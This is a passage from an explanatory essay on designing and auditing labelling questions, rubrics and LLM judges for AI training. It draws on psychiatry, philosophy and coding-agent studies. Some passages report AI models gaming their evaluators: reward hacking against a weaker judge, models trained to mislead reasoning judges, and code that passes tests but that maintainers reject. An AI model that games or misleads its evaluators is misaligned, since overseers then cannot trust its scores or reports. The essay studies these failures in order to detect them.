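| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, the rubric-trained model won almost every time. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the model may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. On science tasks, the two judges came to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models, so a rubric-free verdict can depend heavily on the judge. This is a reason for some caution about Mahmoud and colleagues' results too, although all three of their judges leaned the same way.

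Developers can use different rewards for different kinds of questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that used automatic checks for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either alone.

Evidence from human judges is scarcer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after rubric training, and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. Their average score for the plans rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Because the comparison was with the untrained model, another kind of training might have improved the plans as much. A panel of leading models graded the same plans under the same guidelines, but agreed with the experts only weakly, with a kappa of 0.30.

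## When replacing the question is justified

A replacement question can omit part of what a developer wants to know and still be the best question to ask. The strongest argument for replacement goes like this:

1. A question that raters cannot answer consistently yields little information.
2. Raters can answer the replacement question consistently.
3. Their answers bear on the target question.
4. The replacement question is therefore the better instrument.

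OpenAI gave roughly this argument for asking WebGPT's raters whether claims were supported instead of whether they were true. The argument is good, but how far it applies depends on what the developer needs the labels for.

### How much inconsistent labels can reveal

Suppose raters compare two answers and each rater picks the better one 60% of the time, with independent mistakes that favour neither side. Two raters then agree on 52% of comparisons (0.6² + 0.4²), a kappa of 0.04. A majority vote of 101 such raters would still be right about 98% of the time, although most teams would scrap a question with agreement this low.

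Developers don't pay 101 raters per item, and they don't need to if they only want to compare two models. If model A's answer is better on 65% of prompts, and a single rater picks the better answer 60% of the time, raters will prefer A's answer on 53% of prompts (0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4). With one label on each of 10,000 prompts, the standard error is half a percentage point, so this result is six standard errors from an even split. A developer can then be confident that A is the better model, even though individual labels are often wrong.

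The same labels would be nearly useless for finding the bad answers among the 10,000. The calculation also fails if the mistakes consistently favour one kind of answer, for example longer ones. An inconsistent question yields little information per label, but whether it is still usable depends on how many labels the developer can buy and whether the developer needs a verdict on each item. Some inconsistency also reflects real differences in values, in which case the disagreement is informative.

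### Explicit criteria in psychiatry

A developer can measure whether a replacement question gets consistent answers. For instance, detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement about hateful tweets. But psychiatry's experience shows that people can easily overstate such a gain.

In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-III, the third edition of its manual of mental disorders. It gave explicit criteria for each disorder, whereas the previous edition had described many of them vaguely. Robert Spitzer chaired the group that wrote DSM-III. He and his colleagues had already argued that psychiatrists disagreed mainly because they used different criteria, and that specifying the criteria would make diagnosis more reliable and more valid.

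*The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* (Kirk and Kutchins, 1994) traces how the manual's developers argued that it was reliable. In 1974, Spitzer and Fleiss recalculated the results of six older studies as kappas and concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis was "not good". *DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer, Forman and Nee, 1979) then reported higher kappas for 281 adult patients whom clinicians had diagnosed using a draft of the new manual.

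| Study | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Six studies from before DSM-III | 0.52 on average |
| DSM-III trial, two clinicians at the same interview | 0.78 |
| DSM-III trial, two separate interviews | 0.66 |
| DSM-III-R study (1992), psychiatric patients | 0.61 on average |
| DSM-III-R study (1992), people who were not patients | 0.37 on average |

The DSM-III figures are for the main clinical disorders. For personality and developmental disorders, the figures were 0.61 when two clinicians attended the same interview and 0.54 when they held separate ones. The 0.78 overstates how well clinicians agree, because two clinicians at the same interview hear the same answers from the patient.

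Kirk and Kutchins point out that no study ever compared DSM-III directly with an earlier edition. In one set of 13 kappas for children, six were a perfect 1.0, and three of those were each based on a single patient. The DSM-III trials also counted two clinicians as agreeing perfectly if they chose the same broad class of disorder, even if one diagnosed a paranoid personality disorder and the other a narcissistic one. A labelling team can raise its agreement the same way by merging answer options before calculating it.

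The 1992 study should have shown the new approach at its best, since its clinicians had several rounds of training and followed a structured interview. Kirk and Kutchins conclude from its results that reliability had improved very little in three decades. That may be slightly too harsh, because 0.61 is higher than the old average of 0.52, and the studies differed in their patients and methods. But ordinary clinicians without this training would probably have agreed less. The planners of the trials for DSM-5, the 2013 edition, called a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 a realistic goal, and that range includes the old average that had helped persuade psychiatrists they had a crisis.

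Kirk and Kutchins also describe a shift in the question from validity to reliability. Many of the attacks on psychiatry in the 1960s and 1970s concerned validity, including whether mental illness was a sound concept. A few research psychiatrists concentrated on reliability, partly because it looked easier to fix. They argued that an unreliable diagnosis could not be valid. That is true, but a reliable diagnosis can still be invalid. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the later trials, still describes reliability as "the first test of validity".

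Some critics argue that DSM-III made diagnoses less valid, because clinicians began to count listed symptoms and gave less attention to everything else about the patient. Suppose a disorder requires any four symptoms from a list of eight. Two patients can receive the same diagnosis without sharing any listed symptom, while a third with three severe symptoms receives no diagnosis. Clinicians could agree perfectly about all three patients even if the first two had different illnesses. The criticism is plausible but hard to prove, because for most mental disorders psychiatrists had no independent test, such as a blood test, to check diagnoses made with either the old manual or the new one.

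### What it takes to bear on the target

The most important part of the argument is the claim that answers to the replacement question are evidence about the target. It is also the easiest part to accept too quickly, because almost any sensible replacement has some connection with its target. The justification depends on how much a label should change the developer's opinion about the target.

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's claims are true, and that its cited sources support 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a supported claim is true is

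(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.86

This is only a little higher than the 80% the developer could have assumed without any labels. An unsupported claim has a 50% chance of being true, which is much further from 80%. Asking about support therefore works fairly well if the developer sends unsupported claims to an expert, but badly if it prints "verified" next to the supported ones.

These rates can also change. If training teaches the chatbot to find a source for almost anything, its sources might come to support 90% of its false claims as well. Supported and unsupported claims would then both have an 80% chance of being true, so the labels would no longer help distinguish true claims from false ones. A developer's check of the connection from before training would no longer hold, even though raters could still answer as consistently as before.

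Even if a replacement question gets consistent answers that bear on the target, the original may still be better. As in the earlier example with invented correlations, the replacement's more reliable labels can track the target better than the original's with one rater per item but worse with two. People who argue for a replacement also tend to compare a carefully designed question with an original that raters answered in a hurry and without evidence. A fairer comparison would spend the same money on the original question, perhaps on raters with relevant expertise or on time to search for sources.

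### Whether a vague question has anything to lose

A defender of replacement can make the bolder claim that if "good" has no definite meaning, neither does the question "is this answer good?", so a checklist that replaces the question can't leave anything out.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out the best-known account of how an exact concept can replace a vague one, which he called explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, the work starts with examples and informal explanations that pick out which use of the old concept matters. Carnap then judged the new concept by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

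- Similarity. People can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness. Explicit rules govern its use.
- Fruitfulness. It helps people to formulate general laws or connects with successful theories.
- Simplicity. This decides between candidates that do equally well on the rest.

Carnap's example was replacing "warmer", in the sense of how things feel, with "temperature". *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) explains how this meets the criteria. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers make the concept exact, and it appears in simple laws about gases. Similarity can give way to the other criteria. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, even though whales had been a clear case, because the new classification was more useful to them.

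"Supported by the cited source" does well on exactness and simplicity, and reasonably well on similarity to "true" when the sources are good. Fruitfulness is harder to show. Temperature was a fruitful concept because it helped predict things outside its definition, such as the pressure of a gas. To show that a support score is fruitful in this sense, we would need more than high agreement among raters. We would need evidence that the score predicts, for example, which answers experts later find to be wrong or which ones lead users into serious mistakes.

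Explication can also reveal that one question was really two. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, Carnap noticed, they can mean either of the following:

- absolute confirmation: P(H | E) is above some threshold
- incremental confirmation: P(H | E) > P(H)

Suppose a small study raises the probability that moderate coffee drinking prevents heart disease from 20% to 35%. The study confirms the hypothesis incrementally, because it raises the probability, but not absolutely if the threshold for that is 50%. Two raters asked whether the study "supports" the claim could disagree only because they have different senses of the word in mind. Instructions that separate the two senses would raise agreement without reducing validity, as long as the developer picks the sense it needs or asks about both.

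P. F. Strawson objected that explication doesn't solve the problems that made people want clarity. He said that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject", and compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Pinder gives an example based on one of Strawson's. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke, and neither seems to be mistaken, so it is puzzling whether the plate is really warm. If they talk about temperature instead, a thermometer can show that one of them is wrong, but they still don't know what to say about warmth.

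Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. Nobody would accuse a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, a machine for cutting very thin slices, of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Carnap also thought that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is imprecise, so nothing is lost if they disappear when people speak more exactly.

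Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, supports Carnap's method but finds this reply inadequate, because the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's inquirer has one about the everyday concept. Developers can be in either position. A developer who wants to know whether a citation feature works can ask whether the source supports the claim without changing the subject, since a citation should provide that support. A developer who wants to know whether the chatbot misleads people is asking about truth, which support labels don't measure.

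Maher also points out that a person has to understand an old concept well to judge whether a new one is similar enough to it. A developer who calls a checklist a good replacement for "is this answer good?" therefore relies on an understanding of what "good" means. This counts against the idea that a vague question has no content to lose, because if "good" had no content, no checklist could be a better or worse replacement for it.

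Vague words also have clear cases. Raters may disagree about two middling answers, but they will agree that an answer is bad if it tells someone to fight a house fire by opening all the windows. A checklist that gives this answer full marks misses part of what raters mean by "bad". And many questions that raters answer inconsistently aren't vague, such as whether people first landed on the Moon in 1968.

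In some borderline cases, there is no fact about which answer is better, so replacing the question loses no information. This may be true when one answer is friendlier, the other is shorter, and nobody has specified who the user is. A rule that favours the shorter answer still makes a choice on the users' behalf, and the developer should defend it as a choice instead of presenting it as a discovery about quality.

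Pinder observes that Strawson's complaint about scientific concepts applies only when the new concept fully replaces the old one. People who keep both can use what they learn about one to draw conclusions about the other. Maher points out that if the two have matched in other cases, there is some reason to expect them to match in a new one. He adds that people can translate an argument about the new concept back into ordinary terms and see whether it still convinces them. A developer can keep both concepts by asking raters about support on every item and about truth on some of them. The support labels are then evidence about truth, and the items with both labels give the developer some idea of how strong that evidence is.

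### What follows from a text

A developer who replaces "true" with "supported" still has to say what counts as support. Language researchers argued over nearly the same question in the 2000s, after the Recognizing Textual Entailment competitions began. Systems had to decide whether a sentence followed from a short text, and human annotators supplied the correct answers. Under one influential definition, the sentence follows if people who read the text would typically infer that it is most probably true.

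Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) wanted a tighter definition. They complained that some of the annotators' supposed inferences depended on a lot of world knowledge that not every reader has. If a system gets one of these wrong, it is unclear whether it misunderstood the language or lacked a fact.

Christopher Manning defended the judgement of ordinary readers. In the talk *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), he described the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires. This view suits practical uses. If a system reads that Jorma Ollila took the helm of Nokia in 1992, someone building a database of company executives wants it to record him as chief executive, even though that doesn't strictly follow.

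Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, test definitions of both kinds against examples. Strict logic is sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad. Readers of "most of the passengers survived" naturally conclude that some died, though the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. Conversely, a set of mathematical axioms logically implies theorems that almost no reader could derive from them.

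Readers' inferences are also an imperfect guide. Someone who reads that John entered a raffle with a million tickets will infer that he probably lost, but the text doesn't say so. Someone who reads that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath won't think about whether he has a morbid fear of bathing, though the text clearly rules it out.

Korman and colleagues conclude that a sentence follows from a text if readers would typically be *justified* in inferring it. They add that this depends on who the readers are. Chemists who read that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green can infer that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, because they know that these are the same substance, but most people couldn't.

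This definition handles the examples better than its rivals do, but it may not make annotators more consistent. Although it is more exact, it requires more judgement from them, because they have to decide what a certain group of readers knows and what would justify those readers in drawing a conclusion. Korman and colleagues defend the definition with examples, not with measurements of agreement.

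The same difficulty affects citation checks. The test for attribution relies on a "generic hearer", and raters from different countries may imagine different hearers. A developer can settle some of the resulting disagreements by naming the intended reader. For a medical chatbot, it matters a great deal whether that reader is a doctor or a patient.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers face a similar choice when they write instructions for other people to apply. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, which fixes the answer in advance. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, which states the aim and leaves someone to judge each case. Drivers and police can predict how the rule will apply, but it forbids some safe driving, such as 55 on an empty road in good weather, and allows some dangerous driving, such as 50 in thick fog. Judges applying the standard can treat both cases sensibly,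 though they may disagree about what counts as reasonable care on a rainy evening.

An instruction that is easy for raters to apply can still produce wrong labels. Suppose a developer tells raters to mark an answer as unsafe if it gives a drug dose without advising the user to see a doctor. Raters would then mark an answer as unsafe for accurately repeating the dosing instructions on a packet of ibuprofen, but not for telling a user with crushing chest pain to lie down and wait, since that answer mentions no dose. The instruction "Mark the answer as unsafe if following it could seriously harm the user" avoids both errors, but raters will differ over how likely the harm has to be.

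Rules work best when there are many similar items, an occasional poor fit does little harm, and people need to know in advance how a case will be decided. They work less well when the people or systems subject to them can adapt. Clear tax rules let people arrange their affairs to fall just outside them, so many countries add a general anti-avoidance provision that lets officials and courts consider the purpose of an arrangement. Training a model against a rubric creates the same problem, because the model can learn to meet the criteria without giving better answers.

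AI companies make this choice when they write down how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) distinguishes between having the model follow clear rules and decision procedures and cultivating good judgement. Anthropic's previous constitution was largely a list of separate principles. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company now thinks its models need to understand why certain behaviour matters, so that they can exercise judgement in "a wide range of novel situations". The new document still contains some firm rules, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

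An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, combined the two approaches. OpenAI intended it to cover every reason for refusing a request, and included default guidance on formatting, such as bullet points. But it also explained how a model should balance a user's autonomy against precautions to avoid harm, which takes judgement even when the list of reasons is complete.

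A few strict rules, such as those Anthropic keeps, are consistent with relying on judgement elsewhere. When a mistake would be catastrophic and justified exceptions are very rare, a rule that is occasionally wrong may be safer than a judgement that a persuasive user can influence.

These documents are mainly instructions for models, but they also affect labels. Azar notes that Anthropic uses its constitution to rank responses during training, a job human raters do in RLHF. Anthropic's decision doesn't show that explained principles produce more valid labels than detailed criteria do. Principles may also suit a capable model better than a hired rater, who might have a minute or so for each item and no chance to ask what a principle means. They are also harder for outsiders to enforce, because people may reasonably disagree about whether a model used good judgement, whereas anyone can check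 whether it broke a ban on helping with bioweapons.

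## How to test whether a redesign has changed what is measured

A developer who asks raters whether each claim is supported can also ask experts whether a sample of the same claims are true, then measure how well the raters' answers predict the experts' answers. This audit has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs the labels are for, including items the developer would normally drop.
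2. Have the usual raters answer the replacement question, with their usual instructions and time limits.
3. Have better-informed people answer the target question about the same items. They need expertise, more time and freedom to look for evidence, and they should not see the raters' labels.
4. Count how many items fall into each combination of answers.
5. Read the items on which the two answers differ, and work out why.

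### An audit of 500 claims

Suppose a developer audits 500 claims from a chatbot that cites its sources.

| | Experts say true | Experts say false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters say supported | 350 | 40 | 390 |
| Raters say unsupported | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 500 |

The two answers match on 400 of the 500 claims, or 80%. A rater who marked every claim as supported without reading it would do slightly better, matching the experts on 82%, because 410 of the claims are true.

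The error rate the developer needs depends on how it uses the labels. If it prints "verified" next to supported claims, 10.3% of those claims (40 of 390) will be false. If it deletes unsupported claims, more than half of the deleted claims (60 of 110) will be true. If it relies on raters to catch false claims, they will miss 44% of them (40 of 90).

The match rate can't distinguish between these errors. If the audit had found 10 supported false claims and 90 unsupported true ones, the match rate would still be 80%, but only 3% of the "verified" claims would be false. If it had found 90 supported false claims and 10 unsupported true ones, 18% would be false, the same as among all the chatbot's claims, so a "verified" label wouldn't make a claim any more likely to be true. The first result would be much better for a medical chatbot, while the second might be acceptable for a brainstorming tool.

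Some of these figures are also more precise than others. The 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the 10.3% figure, but about 10 points for the share of false claims that raters miss, because the sample contains only 90 false claims.

### Reading the mismatches

Suppose the developer then reads the 40 claims that raters called supported and experts called false. In 25 cases the source is wrong, in 10 the raters overlooked a difference between the source and the claim, and in 5 the experts made a mistake. Only the 25 are evidence of narrowing, because in those cases the raters answered their question correctly and the question did not cover the quality of the source. Better training for raters could prevent the 10 oversights, but it would not change the labels in those 25 cases.

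OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to decide whether a model has completed a programming task. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty. Five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the automatic analysis. They found that some tests rejected working code for not matching details that were missing from the instructions, while others checked so little that incomplete code could pass.

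The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken. A parallel review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found 200. The largest difference was in tests that check too little, which were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the parallel review. This may be because a missing requirement is harder to notice than a wrong one. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. An audit that starts from a random sample avoids this problem.

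### When the experts are wrong too

Experts also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter most where the error of interest is rare. Suppose the experts in the 500-claim audit mislabel a random 5% of claims. If 23 of the 390 supported claims were false, the experts would correctly identify about 22 of them and wrongly call about 18 true claims false, for the total of 40 in the table. The true share of false claims among the supported ones would then be 6% instead of 10%.

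The comparison between supported and unsupported claims is more reliable. The same correction leaves the share of false claims among unsupported claims at 45%. Random mistakes by experts make the two groups look more alike than they are, so if an audit finds a large difference between them, the support labels help predict whether a claim is true. A small difference is harder to interpret, because it could come from either uninformative labels or expert mistakes.

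Mistakes that raters and experts share are more dangerous because the audit misses them. If an expert finds the page the chatbot cited as convincing as the rater did, a false claim is counted as supported and true. Experts should therefore look for their own evidence before opening the cited page.

A developer can estimate the noise by having two experts judge some of the items independently. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for LLM judges. On a rubric with verifiable answers, a judge's scores correlated at 0.418 with one person's, which is 88% of the 0.474 correlation between two people's scores. On two rubrics that were more subjective, the judges reached only 58% and 66% of the correlation between people, a gap much too large for human disagreement alone to explain.

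If experts still disagree after comparing their evidence, the developer can count the claim as disputed in a third column, because making the experts choose would bring back the problems of forced choice.

### Coding agents judged by tests and by people

Programming offers a good real-world comparison, because people often ask whether code passes the tests instead of whether the project could use it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked both questions in its *Research Update* (2025). It had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent never saw the tests, which came from the programmers who originally did the work.

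The model's code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found that none was ready for the project to use. Four attempts had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete the tasks.

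Apart from errors in the code's main function, the faults were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones. METR could therefore learn little from a pass about the qualities the tests left out. But only four attempts passed, and the reviewers didn't work on these projects themselves. The projects also have unusually high standards, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark scored by tests, and the maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them.

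METR corrected for noise by dividing each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model whose changes maintainers would accept 34% of the time gets a corrected score of 50%. After this correction, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The correction assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they sometimes do, the models' true scores are even lower. On the other hand, the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human programmers normally do, and METR doesn't claim that the models lack the ability. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

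In nearly all the mismatches, the tests passed code that maintainers rejected. Maintainers also looked at some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one issue. This sample wasn't random, but it suggests that failing the tests was a much more reliable sign of bad code than passing them was of code a project could use.

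In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to turn the maintainers' judgement back into explicit criteria. Their employer, Cognition, makes a coding agent. The maintainers who write each task try to get full marks with deliberately bad code, then write a valid solution unlike the reference one to check that it passes. They also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separate them. A developer can do all this before collecting any labels. But the same people write the criteria and the trial solutions, so they are unlikely to discover a requirement that never occurred to them.

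### Rankings

Developers often use labels only to decide which system is better, and a replacement question that lowers every system's score equally does not change that decision. Developers can check whether the replacement question ranks several systems in the same order as expert judgement of whole outputs does.

METR estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model's success rate fell to half. GPT-5 ranked second of five models, at 39 minutes, when tests determined success. Its estimate fell to 2 minutes when maintainers judged the work instead, which tied it for last with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks varied little in length. But the change fits the maintainers' reviews, in which they found GPT-5's code quality weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

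It is tempting to audit one system and use the result to correct the scores of the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula, which for the chatbot's claims is

true share = (supported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of true claims raters mark as supported (350 of 410, or 0.854), and specificity is the share of false claims they mark as unsupported (50 of 90, or 0.556). If raters mark 70% of a second chatbot's claims as supported, the formula estimates that 62% are true, compared with 82% for the first chatbot. Because the formula divides by 0.41, a gap of 8 percentage points in the share of claims marked as supported becomes a gap of 20 points in the estimated share that are true. Any error in the inputs grows in the same way.

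The formula assumes that raters make errors at the same rates for both chatbots. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which the rates differ. On biology questions with known answers, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an LLM judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting both models with the same error rates increased the mistake to 33 points. A method that used a separate labelled sample for each model put Gemma ahead, but by about three times the true margin. A developer that compares systems therefore needs to audit each of them.

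### Dropped items and raters' comments

If a redesign raises agreement partly by dropping hard items, the developer should have experts judge some of the dropped ones. Suppose the redesign dropped 100 claims because raters could not agree on them, and experts find that 45 are false. Only 18% of the kept claims are false, so the dataset makes the chatbot look more accurate than it is and contains too few of the claims that are hardest to judge.

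Dropping items can also make a judge look better. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, the average score from five LLM judges had a rank correlation of 0.501 with experts' scores for summaries. The correlation rose to 0.550 when the researchers instead used the score that at least three judges gave and dropped the 24% of items where no three agreed. Some of the increase may come from the different way of combining scores, but none comes from better judging. The same change lowered the correlation from 0.730 to 0.679 on a set of dialogues, so the effect of dropping items is hard to predict.

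Raters sometimes notice a problem that the answer options don't let them record, as the comments from GopherCite's raters suggested. A free-text box is easy to add, and METR's maintainers had one alongside their fixed list of reasons for rejecting code. If raters repeatedly write that a source is a joke or that an answer misses the point, the replacement question is leaving something out, and the developer can have experts look at those items first. A lack of comments is only weak evidence that the question leaves out nothing important, since raters with a minute per item have little reason to write any.

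### Repeating the audit after training

Suppose the developer trains the chatbot to make more claims that raters call supported, and then audits 500 new claims.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | 350 | 385 |
| Supported and false | 40 | 85 |
| Unsupported and true | 60 | 15 |
| Unsupported and false | 50 | 15 |
| Match rate | 80% | 80% |
| Supported claims that are false | 10.3% | 18.1% |
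| False claims that raters miss | 44% | 85% |

The share of supported claims has risen from 78% to 94%, and the match rate hasn't changed. But the chatbot is slightly less truthful than before, and the support labels now miss most of its false claims. A developer who put the new 94% into the correction formula with the old error rates would calculate that 121% of the claims are true. This impossible result shows that the old audit no longer applies, but with a smaller change the answer would be wrong and still look plausible.

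Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) observed this kind of decline in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker LLM judge as the reward. They knew the correct answers but used them only to check the judge. The reward kept rising, while the model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell.

The researchers tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables. It uses all four cells of the table and is less misleading than a match rate when one answer is much more common. It falls from 0.38 to 0.19 in the invented audits, and in the experiment it fell steadily during training. The researchers also tried training the same model both to write solutions and to criticise them, with the judge reading the criticism before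 deciding. The coefficient then stayed stable for much longer, provided they limited the length of the criticism. Without the limit, the model learned to win almost every time as critic by writing at length.

Most tasks have no answer key, so the developer can't see when accuracy peaks. It can, however, repeat a small expert audit at intervals during training. It can also keep one holistic judgement out of training, such as a comparison, without the rubric, of whole answers from before and after training. If the training score keeps rising while the holistic judgement stalls or falls, the model is probably learning something that only the training score rewards.

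An LLM judge may not be enough to test whether a redesign has changed what is measured. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models on the scores of small judges and evaluated them with a larger judge that took no direct part in that training. With simple judges, the training score rose and the larger judge's score eventually fell, which would alert a developer to the problem. With judges that reasoned before scoring, both scores rose. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model had learned to mislead judges instead of helping users. The same method also misled a different judge on a public benchmark, where the small model beat the comparison model about 90% of the time in creative writing. The larger judge may have been easier to fool because the small judges had learned from it. They had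 not learned from the benchmark's judge, but OpenAI made both that judge and the larger one, so the two may share weaknesses. People therefore need to read at least some of the outputs.

### Comparing designs for an LLM judge

A developer who rewrites the instructions for an LLM judge is also redesigning a labelling task, and can easily run many versions on the same items. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) did this in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* with ten models, three levels of detail in the instructions and four rating scales. The judges rated how positive or how toxic sentences were, and the researchers compared their ratings with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people per sentence.

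Most designs did well. A judge's average rating, converted to a scale from 1 to 7, differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. But changing only the scale could move a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges' toxicity ratings were too high, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Longer instructions that explained the scale reduced this error.

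In a second task, the judges decided whether 600 answers to difficult questions were correct by comparing them with reference answers. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the level of detail in the instructions barely affected it. With the shortest instructions, though, 81% of the judges' errors consisted of accepting a wrong answer, compared with 52% with the longest. Two designs with the same accuracy could therefore suit different purposes, as with the two error cells in the audit of claims. The accuracy figure is probably too high, because the researchers took the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the designs agreed, so an error shared by nearly all the judges would have counted as a correct verdict.

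The best instructions also depend on the model. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had two older models score school essays on five separate criteria, such as organisation and word choice, and then added examples and context to the instructions. On one set of essays, the additions brought GPT-4o's rankings closer to the human ones on all five criteria, with the rank correlation for word choice rising from 0.45 to 0.55. The same additions didn't bring Llama 3.1's rankings closer to the human ones on any criterion, and moved them significantly further away on three, with the correlation for word choice falling from 0.55 to 0.51. A developer who switches models can't assume that instructions validated with the old model will work with the new one.
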